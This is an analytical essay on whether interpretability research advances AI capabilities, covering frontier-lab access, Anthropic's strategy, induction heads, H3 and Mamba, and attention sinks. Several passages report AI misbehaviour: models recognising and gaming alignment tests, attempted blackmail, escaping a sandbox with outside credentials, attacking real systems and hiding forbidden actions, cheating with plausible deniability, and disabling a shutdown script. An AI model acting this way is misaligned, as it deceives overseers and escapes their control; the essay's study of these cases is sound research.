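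By the worked example's figures, the computing power for one Grok 4 would be enough for ten thousand projects with 60 autoencoders each. Because so many groups can do this work, one of them is more likely to find something useful to developers. Any one group's restraint is also less likely to make much difference, since another group, or the developer itself, has enough computing power to run the same experiment. The counterfactual effect of a single analysis-only project may therefore be small even if the field as a whole speeds up AI development. However, skilled researchers are still scarce, and a rare insight could matter a great deal even if the experiment behind it took little computing power.

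A new design also doesn't need frontier-scale compute at the start. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters. Moonshot tried the basic design on a model less than a fiftieth the size of K3.

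## What changes when interpretability researchers train their own large models?

Interpretability researchers at a company that trains frontier models can examine a model before its release, along with its training data and earlier versions. Their employer is also competing to build stronger AI. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety research needs an organisation willing to both build frontier models and study them.

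### The 2023 case for frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls the need for safety research on frontier models a major reason the company exists. Anthropic doubted that anyone could work out from theory alone how advanced AI might fail, so it thought researchers needed experiments. It also doubted that experiments on small models would be enough, because large models differ from them in kind and sometimes gain abilities suddenly.

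Anthropic added four more specific reasons. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only with capable models, such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because they worry about future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that evidence to come only from large models.

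These reasons apply to some interpretability work more than to the rest. Marks and Tegmark could look for a truth direction in Llama 2 because even a modest model encodes simple facts, such as where Chicago is. Researchers who want to find out how deliberate concealment appears in a model's activations need a model that can plan and carry out a deception. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei later encouraged academics to join the field partly because they could study many parts of it without huge computing resources.

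Anthropic admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off. Research meant to make AI safer might speed up the deployment of dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with models "far behind the frontier". That second concern is a reason to work near the frontier, but it doesn't show that a safety-minded company has to lead, and at first Anthropic didn't try to. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed.

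The essay also describes how Anthropic classed interpretability as "alignment science", which tests whether models are really safe, and kept it separate from capabilities research, whose results the company generally did not publish. But the capabilities researchers produced and improved the models that everyone else studied, so an interpretability team can depend on its colleagues' capabilities research even if it does none itself.

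### A test that the model recognised

The best evidence for Anthropic's argument comes from its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda and colleagues describe when explaining why their team changed direction. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

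Lindsey's team at Anthropic got around this by using a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth. They then subtracted that direction while the model took the tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

The 8% figure should be interpreted cautiously, because changing a model's activations can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty of such work, because a model might behave badly either because it no longer suspects a test or because the researchers have disturbed something else. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under study.

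An outsider could have invented the method, which needs only two prompts and access to activations. Other researchers have also studied evaluation awareness in open-weight models by training them on synthetic documents. But only Anthropic could have discovered that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading, because only Anthropic had the weights. Anthropic was also deciding whether to release the model, so an answer some months later would have been too late.

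Models' suspicion that they are being tested remains a problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model isn't supposed to leave. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any recent Claude model outside its own release that it suspected a test, so its low rate may overstate the improvement, as Sonnet 4.5's 0% may have. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it uses interpretability as one of several further checks.

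### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

For most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team had the long-term aim of breaking models down into understandable parts and explaining how those parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason was that newer models leave some of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because two companies report similar changes, the cause is probably not specific to Anthropic's training. The team now wants to monitor activations directly.

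Outsiders could have noticed this to some extent, because anyone who can make a model answer immediately, without written steps, can measure how well it performs. Finding out what the model computes in place of those steps requires access to its activations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. If more capable models generally need to write less, outsiders would probably see the same trend in open-weight models some months later.

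The other main reason was that Anthropic needed to explain why Claude models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team helped investigate several cybersecurity incidents and one that occurred during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a neighbouring team's web page, also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions during evaluations and during the company's internal use of Claude.

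Investigations like these often depend on what the model was computing when it acted, so an analyst needs that model's weights and a record of everything it had seen up to that point. A similar open-weight model is a poor substitute for the one being investigated.

Some of the evidence may exist only inside the company. Transformer describes a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it wasn't supposed to read. The model then gave a range that it described as "tight but not implausibly tight". The output of the tool that puts activations into words described a strategy to cheat while keeping plausible deniability. Such behaviour appears to have occurred only in early versions, so even if Anthropic had published the final weights, outsiders might never have seen this behaviour.

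### What Google DeepMind's researchers could do

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar position a year earlier, for partly different reasons. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged its progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. This accuracy turned out to be a poor measure of their usefulness. For example, the team predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, too, autoencoders did no better than the direction from one pair of prompts.

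The team now starts from a concrete safety problem and tries the simplest method first. It also chooses problems where interpretability researchers can contribute more than other safety researchers. Nanda and colleagues think their main strengths are experience manipulating a model's internals and the habit of testing rival explanations for its behaviour.

One of the team's own examples didn't require access to a model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always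 complied. Any user able to read the model's reasoning could have run this experiment, and the team chose it partly because examining the internals of such a large model was expensive.

Another project was possible only because the team worked at the company. They searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found some awareness of being evaluated, along with odd signs of frustration, such as the remark "My trust in reality is fading". A finished open-weight model comes without such transcripts unless its developer publishes them.

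Nanda and colleagues attribute part of the success of Lindsey's team to this kind of access. They argue that researchers who are among the first to examine a new frontier model, and who have private training data, can make many easy discoveries. Their view carries some weight because they work at a rival company. But they also think their preference for simple methods could help outsiders even more, since such methods tend to need less computing power and engineering.

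A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to its whole approach, arguing that great scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton could hardly have predicted what the study of mechanics would lead to. If that's right, companies may be giving up the work that matters most in the long run, and outsiders are well placed to continue it. Cammarata's study of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, for example, needed only a model that anyone can download.

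The change of direction may also make the work less dual-use. A general fact about how neurons store concepts could help every developer, but an explanation of why one version of Mythos concealed its actions mostly helps the company that trained it. Some risk remains because that company still gets a more reliable product.

### What the findings justify

The findings that required a frontier company's access were mostly about that company's own models. Anthropic needed to know why Claude attacked real systems because Anthropic had built Claude. This is a strong argument for any company with a frontier model to employ interpretability researchers and give them full access, but a much weaker one for starting such a company, since without the model there would have been no incident to investigate.

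A defender of Anthropic could reply that the findings also help with models nobody has built yet. Nanda and colleagues treat Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best available stand-ins for future models that will recognise tests even more reliably. This part of the 2023 argument holds up best. Its strength depends on how long outsiders would have to wait to study the same behaviour, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to six months. A delay of that length makes an audit before release impossible, but it matters less for research on a general problem, such as how models represent being tested.

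Outsiders can also get access to large models without training their own. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three AI evaluation organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each can use the training data, source code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that it needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate questions such as whether training rewarded the model for working against its developers. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

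This arrangement is much closer to what Lindsey's team has than an open-weight model would be. But thezvi points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI also decides how long it lasts. And it still has the dual-use problem, because Goodfire's main task includes debugging training runs.

### What a safety-minded competitor adds to the race

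The main objection to Anthropic's strategy is that a company can't train frontier models only to study them. It has to sell them to pay for them, and its competitors then have to respond. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay barely discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and Matuschak thinks a company that claims it will resist that pressure owes its readers a detailed explanation. He also says the essay doesn't explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

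Later events give this complaint some support. Anthropic, which held back its first model in 2022, released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and thezvi introduced it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* as the most powerful model in the world. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside the company, shows how the safety argument itself can push a company in this direction. It argues that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and the dangers it lists include a failed pretraining run and missing out on a series of small improvements in method. On this view, almost any advance in capabilities helps safety research by keeping the company at the frontier, so the argument gives a company no way to decide when to stop.

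The developer of a frontier model can also use it to build the next one. METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate concerns an internal model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5.2. thezvi thinks it contradicts Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's own threshold for automated research. An open-weight model can speed up research too, but the people who download it to study it didn't build or release it.

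An interpretability team can add to all this without training or improving a model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that pay extra for explanations of decisions. His example was mortgage lending, where the law can require such explanations. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as adding that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that customers sometimes react the same way. So a respected interpretability team probably helps the company hire engineers and sell its models, even if none of the team's findings are used in training.

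Amodei regards this as an advantage because rivals will copy responsible practices if they attract staff and customers, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". thezvi agrees that this can work, but objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence also encourages others to race, and that a company could set the same good example from second place.

### Would others build the models anyway?

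Amodei usually replies that nobody can prevent powerful AI, but people can influence how it arrives: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." If so, a safety-minded company has little effect on whether dangerous models exist, but it greatly affects how well people understand them.

This counterfactual claim leaves open how much sooner the models arrive because Anthropic is competing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, reproduces part of Amodei's second essay on the pace of AI, in which he writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This would seem to limit the harm, since no single company's absence could delay the frontier by more than a few months.

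This estimate assumes that the rivals would have moved just as fast with one fewer competitor, which thezvi denies. A smaller gap between competitors means that leading does less harm, but it also weakens Anthropic's original argument, because safety research then has less need of the lead. Researchers at a second-place company only a few months behind can study nearly the same dangers without setting the pace.

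The reply also affects what a company is willing to promise. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) describes how the company dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with the belief that others would build the models anyway, because a pause would then only let somebody else take the lead. But if two companies are a month apart and both follow the rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses. Each would be right that the other was going ahead, partly because the other was reasoning the same way.

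Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was announced in the sequel to a September essay that had called for slower AI development. Mathur adds that the company moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens who had moved already, many of them from the teams that train and run its models.

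The delay shows that competition leaves a company some room for restraint. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, though short compared with the years basic research can take. Along with the delay, Anthropic introduced a safeguard that only a company training its own models could adopt. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make a model harder to monitor. If training choices are making written reasoning less informative, analysts who receive only the finished model are too late to object.

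### Models trained to be readable

Some researchers train their own models for a different reason, to make them easier to understand. These models don't need to be near the frontier, and so far they haven't been.

The best-known recent attempt is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). Gao and colleagues trained small language models on computer code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. In an ordinary model, each neuron has too many connections for an analyst to follow when working out what it does.

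The team then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task didn't need. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python with a matching single or double quotation mark. The circuit for this was small enough to describe in full. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later in the model, an attention mechanism, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type to the end of the text. The model then predicts the matching mark. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

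The researchers estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar ability. On that basis, a sparse equivalent of GPT-4 would take between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, about 4 to 40 times the estimate for Grok 4. Larger sparse models offered a better balance of ability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A month later, Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that any method of building interpretable models would become efficient enough for frontier models.

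Guide Labs, a start-up, claims a much smaller penalty for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that it released in February 2026. As in the concept bottleneck models described earlier, Steerling's internal state passes through a layer of concepts before the model predicts the next token. About 33,000 of the concepts have labels that the company supplied for training, and the model learned roughly 100,000 more without supplied labels. Each concept contributes separately to the prediction, so a user can see which ones made a particular word more likely and can switch one off. The design's weakness is a further channel that carries whatever the concepts leave out, because something important could pass through it unlabelled. Guide Labs reports that the model performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data.

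OpenAI's sparse transformers are very unlikely to advance the frontier directly, because a company gains nothing by selling a model that takes hundreds of times as much computing power as its rivals' models. The same inefficiency limits their use for safety. If nobody deploys a sparse model, its readable circuits don't make any deployed system safer, and its value lies in what researchers can learn from it about ordinary models. OpenAI's team has begun to connect sparse models to ordinary ones for this purpose. If this works, the research will be as dual-use as the direct study of ordinary models.

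Steerling has the opposite problem. People might use an interpretable model that performs almost as well as its competitors, which is good for safety. But if it also learns from less data, as Guide Labs claims, developers short of data have a reason to copy the design even if they never inspect its concepts.

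## Has studying existing models led to more capable ones?

Researchers have used findings about how trained models work internally to design new ones, and some of those designs now run in large commercial systems. The best-documented case starts with the induction head, a mechanism Anthropic researchers found in small language models. Less than a year after Anthropic published its main study of induction heads, a Stanford-led group had used that research to design a partial replacement for a language model's attention mechanism.

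### How an induction head works

A language model can pick up a pattern from the text in its context without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, lets a user teach a model a new task with a few examples in the prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow again. If B followed A earlier in the text, the induction head makes B more likely when A reappears.

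The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Each layer has many heads, which copy information between tokens. Olsson and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the first paragraph of Harry Potter, in which "The Dursleys" appears several times. The model reads the phrase as four tokens, roughly "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". The first head gives every token a record of the token before it, so the record for "leys" is "urs". When the model later reaches "urs" again, the second head finds the token whose record matches, "leys", and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

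Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model isn't repeating a phrase it memorised in training. But after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they predicted "Dursley" again.

Olsson and colleagues analysed copies of 34 models saved at many points in training. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, in the same short period when in-context learning improved. The team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 and then stayed there, whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed this jump.

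The team then changed the design to see whether the jump would move. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. In the new design, each key was a mixture of the token's own key and the key of the token before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixture provides information about the previous token, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement in learning from context, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training. The change was meant to test an explanation, but it is also a small improvement in design because it helps a model learn from context sooner.

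The evidence was strong for small models, where removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but only correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the removal test to somewhat larger models. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted made-up token sequences no better than chance when all their induction heads were switched off, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. But artificial sequences favour a copying mechanism, so the result doesn't establish how much of ordinary in-context learning depends on it.

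*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) is a later theoretical study of how induction heads form. It found that, in a simplified two-layer model, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length quadruples that time. Developers who train models on long texts might find this useful.

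Anthropic trained all 34 models in the original study, so it wasn't analysis-only research. The larger models were also used in other company projects, while the small ones were trained specifically for the study. The small models provided the strongest evidence, and they needed so little computing power that a university could have trained them. The largest of these had six layers and about 42 million parameters, excluding its vocabulary tables, and was trained on about 10 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

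### From a finding to a new layer

The group that built on the discovery was working on state space models, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary called the state. At step i the model computes

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

where u is the input, x is the state, y is the output, and the capital letters stand for matrices of weights. These models are attractive because they are fast on long texts. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. The cost of a state space model grows only slightly faster than the length. But in 2022 state space models were still clearly worse than Transformers at predicting language.

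In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state space models did worse than attention-based models at language modeling, using two tests they credit to Olsson and colleagues. In the induction head test, a special marker appears once within a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative recall test, the model sees a sequence of letters paired with numbers and has to produce the number paired with the final letter. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

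The table shows the accuracy of small two-layer models on both tests, and the perplexity of 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | Induction head test | Associative recall test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
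| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the two older state space designs lacked two abilities: remembering a token that followed a particular event, and comparing tokens across a text. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. In its simplest form, its output is

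Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, each produced by its own set of weights, and ⊙ multiplies numbers in matching positions. The formula works from the inside out. In the example above, the shift component delays its input by one token, so the layer still has "a" available when it reads 2. Multiplying by V passes the 2 on because the token before it was "a". The diagonal component stores the 2 for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying by Q outputs it when "a" appears again at the end.

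Like the first head in Anthropic's circuit, the shift component gives each token a record of the token before it. An appendix to the H3 paper makes this connection explicit. It sketches how two layers of attention would solve the recall test, with the first layer acting as an approximate shift.

H3 performed almost as well as the Transformer on web text. A hybrid with two attention layers and ten H3 layers beat the Transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6 against 20.6. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a public collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable Transformer.

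Fu and colleagues compared their larger hybrids with public models that other groups had trained, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. H3 without any attention was much weaker than its perplexity suggests. With no examples in the prompt, the 125-million-parameter version averaged 40.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 50.1 for a Transformer of the same size and 53.9 for the hybrid.

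### What became of H3

No leading language model uses H3 itself, but the ideas and tests behind it outlasted it. Its successor, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), replaced attention with long convolutions (weighted sums over earlier tokens). Hyena's designers also credit interpretability research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, quotes them as saying that the work "would not have been possible without" inspiring research on how Transformers work, including the induction heads study.

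Later that year, *Zoology* (2023) found that designs of this kind still trailed attention mostly because they were worse at recalling information from earlier in the text. It introduced a harder test, multi-query associative recall, in which the model has to look up several keys in one sequence. The same group then designed Based, which combines ordinary attention over short distances with a form of attention that needs less computation.

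This line of research reached commercial models mainly through Mamba, a state space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023. Dao had also been joint lead author on the H3 paper. Mamba simplified H3's structure and made the memory depend on the token being read, so the model could keep some information and discard the rest. Gu and Dao tested Mamba on an induction head task, citing Olsson and colleagues for the task. In late 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined layers from Mamba's successor with a smaller number of attention layers.

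Kimi K3's design is based on Kimi Linear, a smaller model that is also a hybrid. For every layer of full attention, Kimi Linear has three layers that use a more efficient substitute. Moonshot's researchers tested that substitute on multi-query associative recall, among other tasks, before they scaled it up. So a test that grew out of the study of induction heads helped to check the design of a model only a few months behind the frontier.

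Interpretability research deserves less credit for the later architectures. Fu and colleagues took their tests directly from Anthropic's study, and Gu and Dao cited the study for one test among several. By the time of Kimi Linear, associative recall had become a standard test that a designer could run without knowing about induction heads. Companies adopt hybrids mostly because they are faster and need less memory on long texts, and nobody had to look inside a model to see those advantages.

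### Attention sinks

A second case concerns long conversations, which eventually fill the memory a model uses to store earlier tokens. In 2023, researchers led by Guangxuan Xiao at MIT found that predictions collapsed when the first tokens were dropped to free space. Keeping just the first four tokens, along with the most recent ones, restored the model's performance. The content of those four hardly mattered, since line breaks in their place worked nearly as well.

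The reason lies in how attention divides its weight. A head gives each available token a score s and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Each head's attention weights add up to one, so a head still has to put its attention somewhere when no token is relevant. Models learn to put it on the first tokens, which every later token can see. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The same positions often hold outlier activations, a few numbers far larger than the rest, which make it harder to compress a model to lower precision.

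Once developers understood this, they could give the head a way to attend to nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models in which every head learns an extra number b that joins the sum:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Suppose a head gives each of three tokens a score of −4. The ordinary formula gives each a weight of one third, although none is relevant. With b = 0, each gets about 0.017, so the three together receive about 5% of the attention and the rest is assigned to no token.

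Alibaba's Qwen team reached a similar result with a different method in May 2025. They multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. This lets the model reduce the output of a head that has nothing to contribute. The team compared many variants in models of up to 15 billion parameters and found that the gate improved predictions, made training more stable and nearly eliminated attention sinks. A few months later, Qwen adopted the gate in Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters.

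In this case, the original research was mostly analysis-only. Xiao's team studied open-weight models such as Llama 2, and companies with enough computing power to train new models made the change in design. We would expect this division of labour from NicholasKross's argument about the analysis-only laboratory.

Image models had a similar fault, which was fixed in much the same way. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria found that large vision Transformers were using patches of plain background to store information about the whole picture, which left bright specks in maps of the models' attention. The team added a few blank tokens, called registers, for the models to use as scratch space. The specks disappeared, and the models became better at tasks such as locating objects. Meta's DINOv3, a leading vision model from 2025, includes registers.

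### The case that analysis drives progress

The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts thinks such examples are common. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) in August 2025 for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He credits the discovery of induction heads with better state space models, such as H3 and Based, and the discovery of register tokens with better vision Transformers. He also argues that long study of attention, including sinks and outlier values, led to many fundamental improvements.

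Potts's oldest example may be the best. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to display what the units of an image classifier respond to, and applied it to the previous year's winning design. The pictures showed that some first-layer filters were doing almost nothing, and that the second layer contained artefacts from sampling the image too coarsely. In response, Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and placed them closer together. Potts describes the resulting classifier as state of the art on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark.

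| Finding | Who trained the models studied | Who analysed them | Scale | What followed | Use in leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak first-layer filters (2013) | Zeiler and Fergus, following an existing design | Zeiler and Fergus | About 60 million parameters | A better image classifier | Yes at the time, but replaced since |
| Induction heads (2022) | Anthropic | Anthropic | From one layer to 13 billion parameters | H3, Hyena, Mamba and tests of recall | H3 no; Kimi K3 uses a related hybrid design |
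| Attention sinks (2023) | Meta and other developers of open-weight models | MIT, Meta and others | Up to 70 billion parameters | Sink terms and a new reason to use gates | In gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next; unknown for closed models |
| Misused background patches (2023) | Meta and other developers | Meta and Inria | About a billion parameters | Register tokens | Yes, in DINOv3 |

Potts has a reason to count interpretability's successes generously, since his essay defends the field against people who dismiss it and he wants more of his colleagues to join. Yet he could name several capability gains and no comparable gain in safety. He gives the example of GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025. As far as the public knows, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without finding a responsible circuit. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later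 provided the kind of safety example he was missing.

### The case that none of it lasts

Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, wrote in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that authors had credited interpretability with advances before the H3 architecture appeared. But as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up as models were scaled up.

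Chan explained this with the Bitter Lesson, AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods able to exploit more computing power eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. He thought the argument applied to almost every attempt to add structure to a neural network. For example, an analyst who finds that models use induction heads might build a special component for recall, but a larger model without it might learn recall anyway.

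*Request*, a 2023 forum thread, began with an appeal to stop advancing AI capabilities. One commenter argued that good interpretability tools would be debugging tools, which speed up progress in neighbouring fields such as computer graphics. Another put the effect of transparency research on capabilities so far at "pretty much zero", and asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena in reply, provided it worked as well as promised.

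Hyena was a weak example because it was new and no leading model used it. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, already ten years old, was a much better one. It meets the demand for a state-of-the-art result, and its designers used pictures of its filters to decide what to change. But larger and deeper networks soon replaced it, so it is weaker evidence against Chan's point about scaling.

The later cases count against that point. Research on attention sinks led to changes that survived in models of around 100 billion parameters, and the far larger Kimi K3 uses a hybrid design that its makers checked with a recall test. Chan's claim was reasonable when he made it, but it is no longer true in general. A narrower version may still be true, because none of these cases shows that interpretability gave a closed frontier model an ability it would otherwise have lacked. Companies such as Anthropic and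 OpenAI publish too little about the design of their leading models for outsiders to check this.

The Bitter Lesson also applies more to some of these changes than to others. H3 had a mechanism built specifically for recall, the kind of added structure Chan had in mind, and it didn't last in that form. A sink term contains no human knowledge about language. It removes the requirement that every head always attend to something, and training determines how the heads use that freedom. Registers are similar. Sink terms and registers both began when somebody noticed a model compensating for a fault in its design, which supports the commenter who compared interpretability to debugging.

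Potts answers the Bitter Lesson with the example of positional encodings, which tell a Transformer the order of its tokens. Early versions gave each position a fixed label. Researchers studied how models used these labels, found the labels' limitations, and developed schemes that helped make today's very long context windows possible. Potts argues that scaling the old labels would not have been enough.

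### What counts as interpretability?

The other side of the argument also cites positional encodings. When someone asked about exceptions to the Bitter Lesson in the discussion of H3, a reply listed improved positional encodings, residual connections (which let a layer add to its input instead of replacing it) and layer normalisation (which keeps activations within a steady range). So both sides agree that these changes lasted, but disagree about whether interpretability deserves any credit for them.

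Potts claims that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he includes informal analysis that relies on intuition and trial and error. With a definition that broad, he is almost certainly right, but the claim is then of little use to a funder judging the risk of a particular project. For example, a developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest error has done this kind of analysis without learning how any of them works.

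The list is shorter if interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Induction heads, attention sinks, registers and the 2013 filters all qualify. Positional encodings qualify only in part, because researchers chose between schemes largely by measuring which gave better predictions. Under a narrower definition, limited to reverse-engineering circuits in detail, only induction heads clearly qualify, and they have influenced leading models less directly than the other three.

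The choice of definition affects who looks responsible. One commenter on the H3 post claimed that all the papers using interpretability to advance capabilities relied on Anthropic's circuits research. The commenter blamed the exploratory nature of that research, arguing that a general study of how Transformers work turns up whatever is easiest to find, most of which helps capabilities. By this reasoning, research aimed at a model's values would be safer. The history of attention sinks doesn't fit this explanation well. Xiao's team had the narrow goal of keeping long conversations running, but they found a general fact about attention that other developers then used for something else. Their goal had nothing to do with safety, though, so the case doesn't show whether research on a model's values would spread in the same way.

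### Would the improvements have come anyway?

A citation or acknowledgement is good evidence that a model's designers read a piece of research, but much weaker evidence that they needed it. The H3 paper itself contains several reasons to doubt that H3's designers needed the research.

Fu and colleagues trace the associative recall test to a paper from 2016, six years before the induction heads study. They took the multiplications in their layer from linear attention, an existing technique. Much of the speed came from FlashConv, a method for running state space models efficiently on GPUs that did not draw on interpretability research. Someone could have assembled most of these parts without knowing about induction heads.

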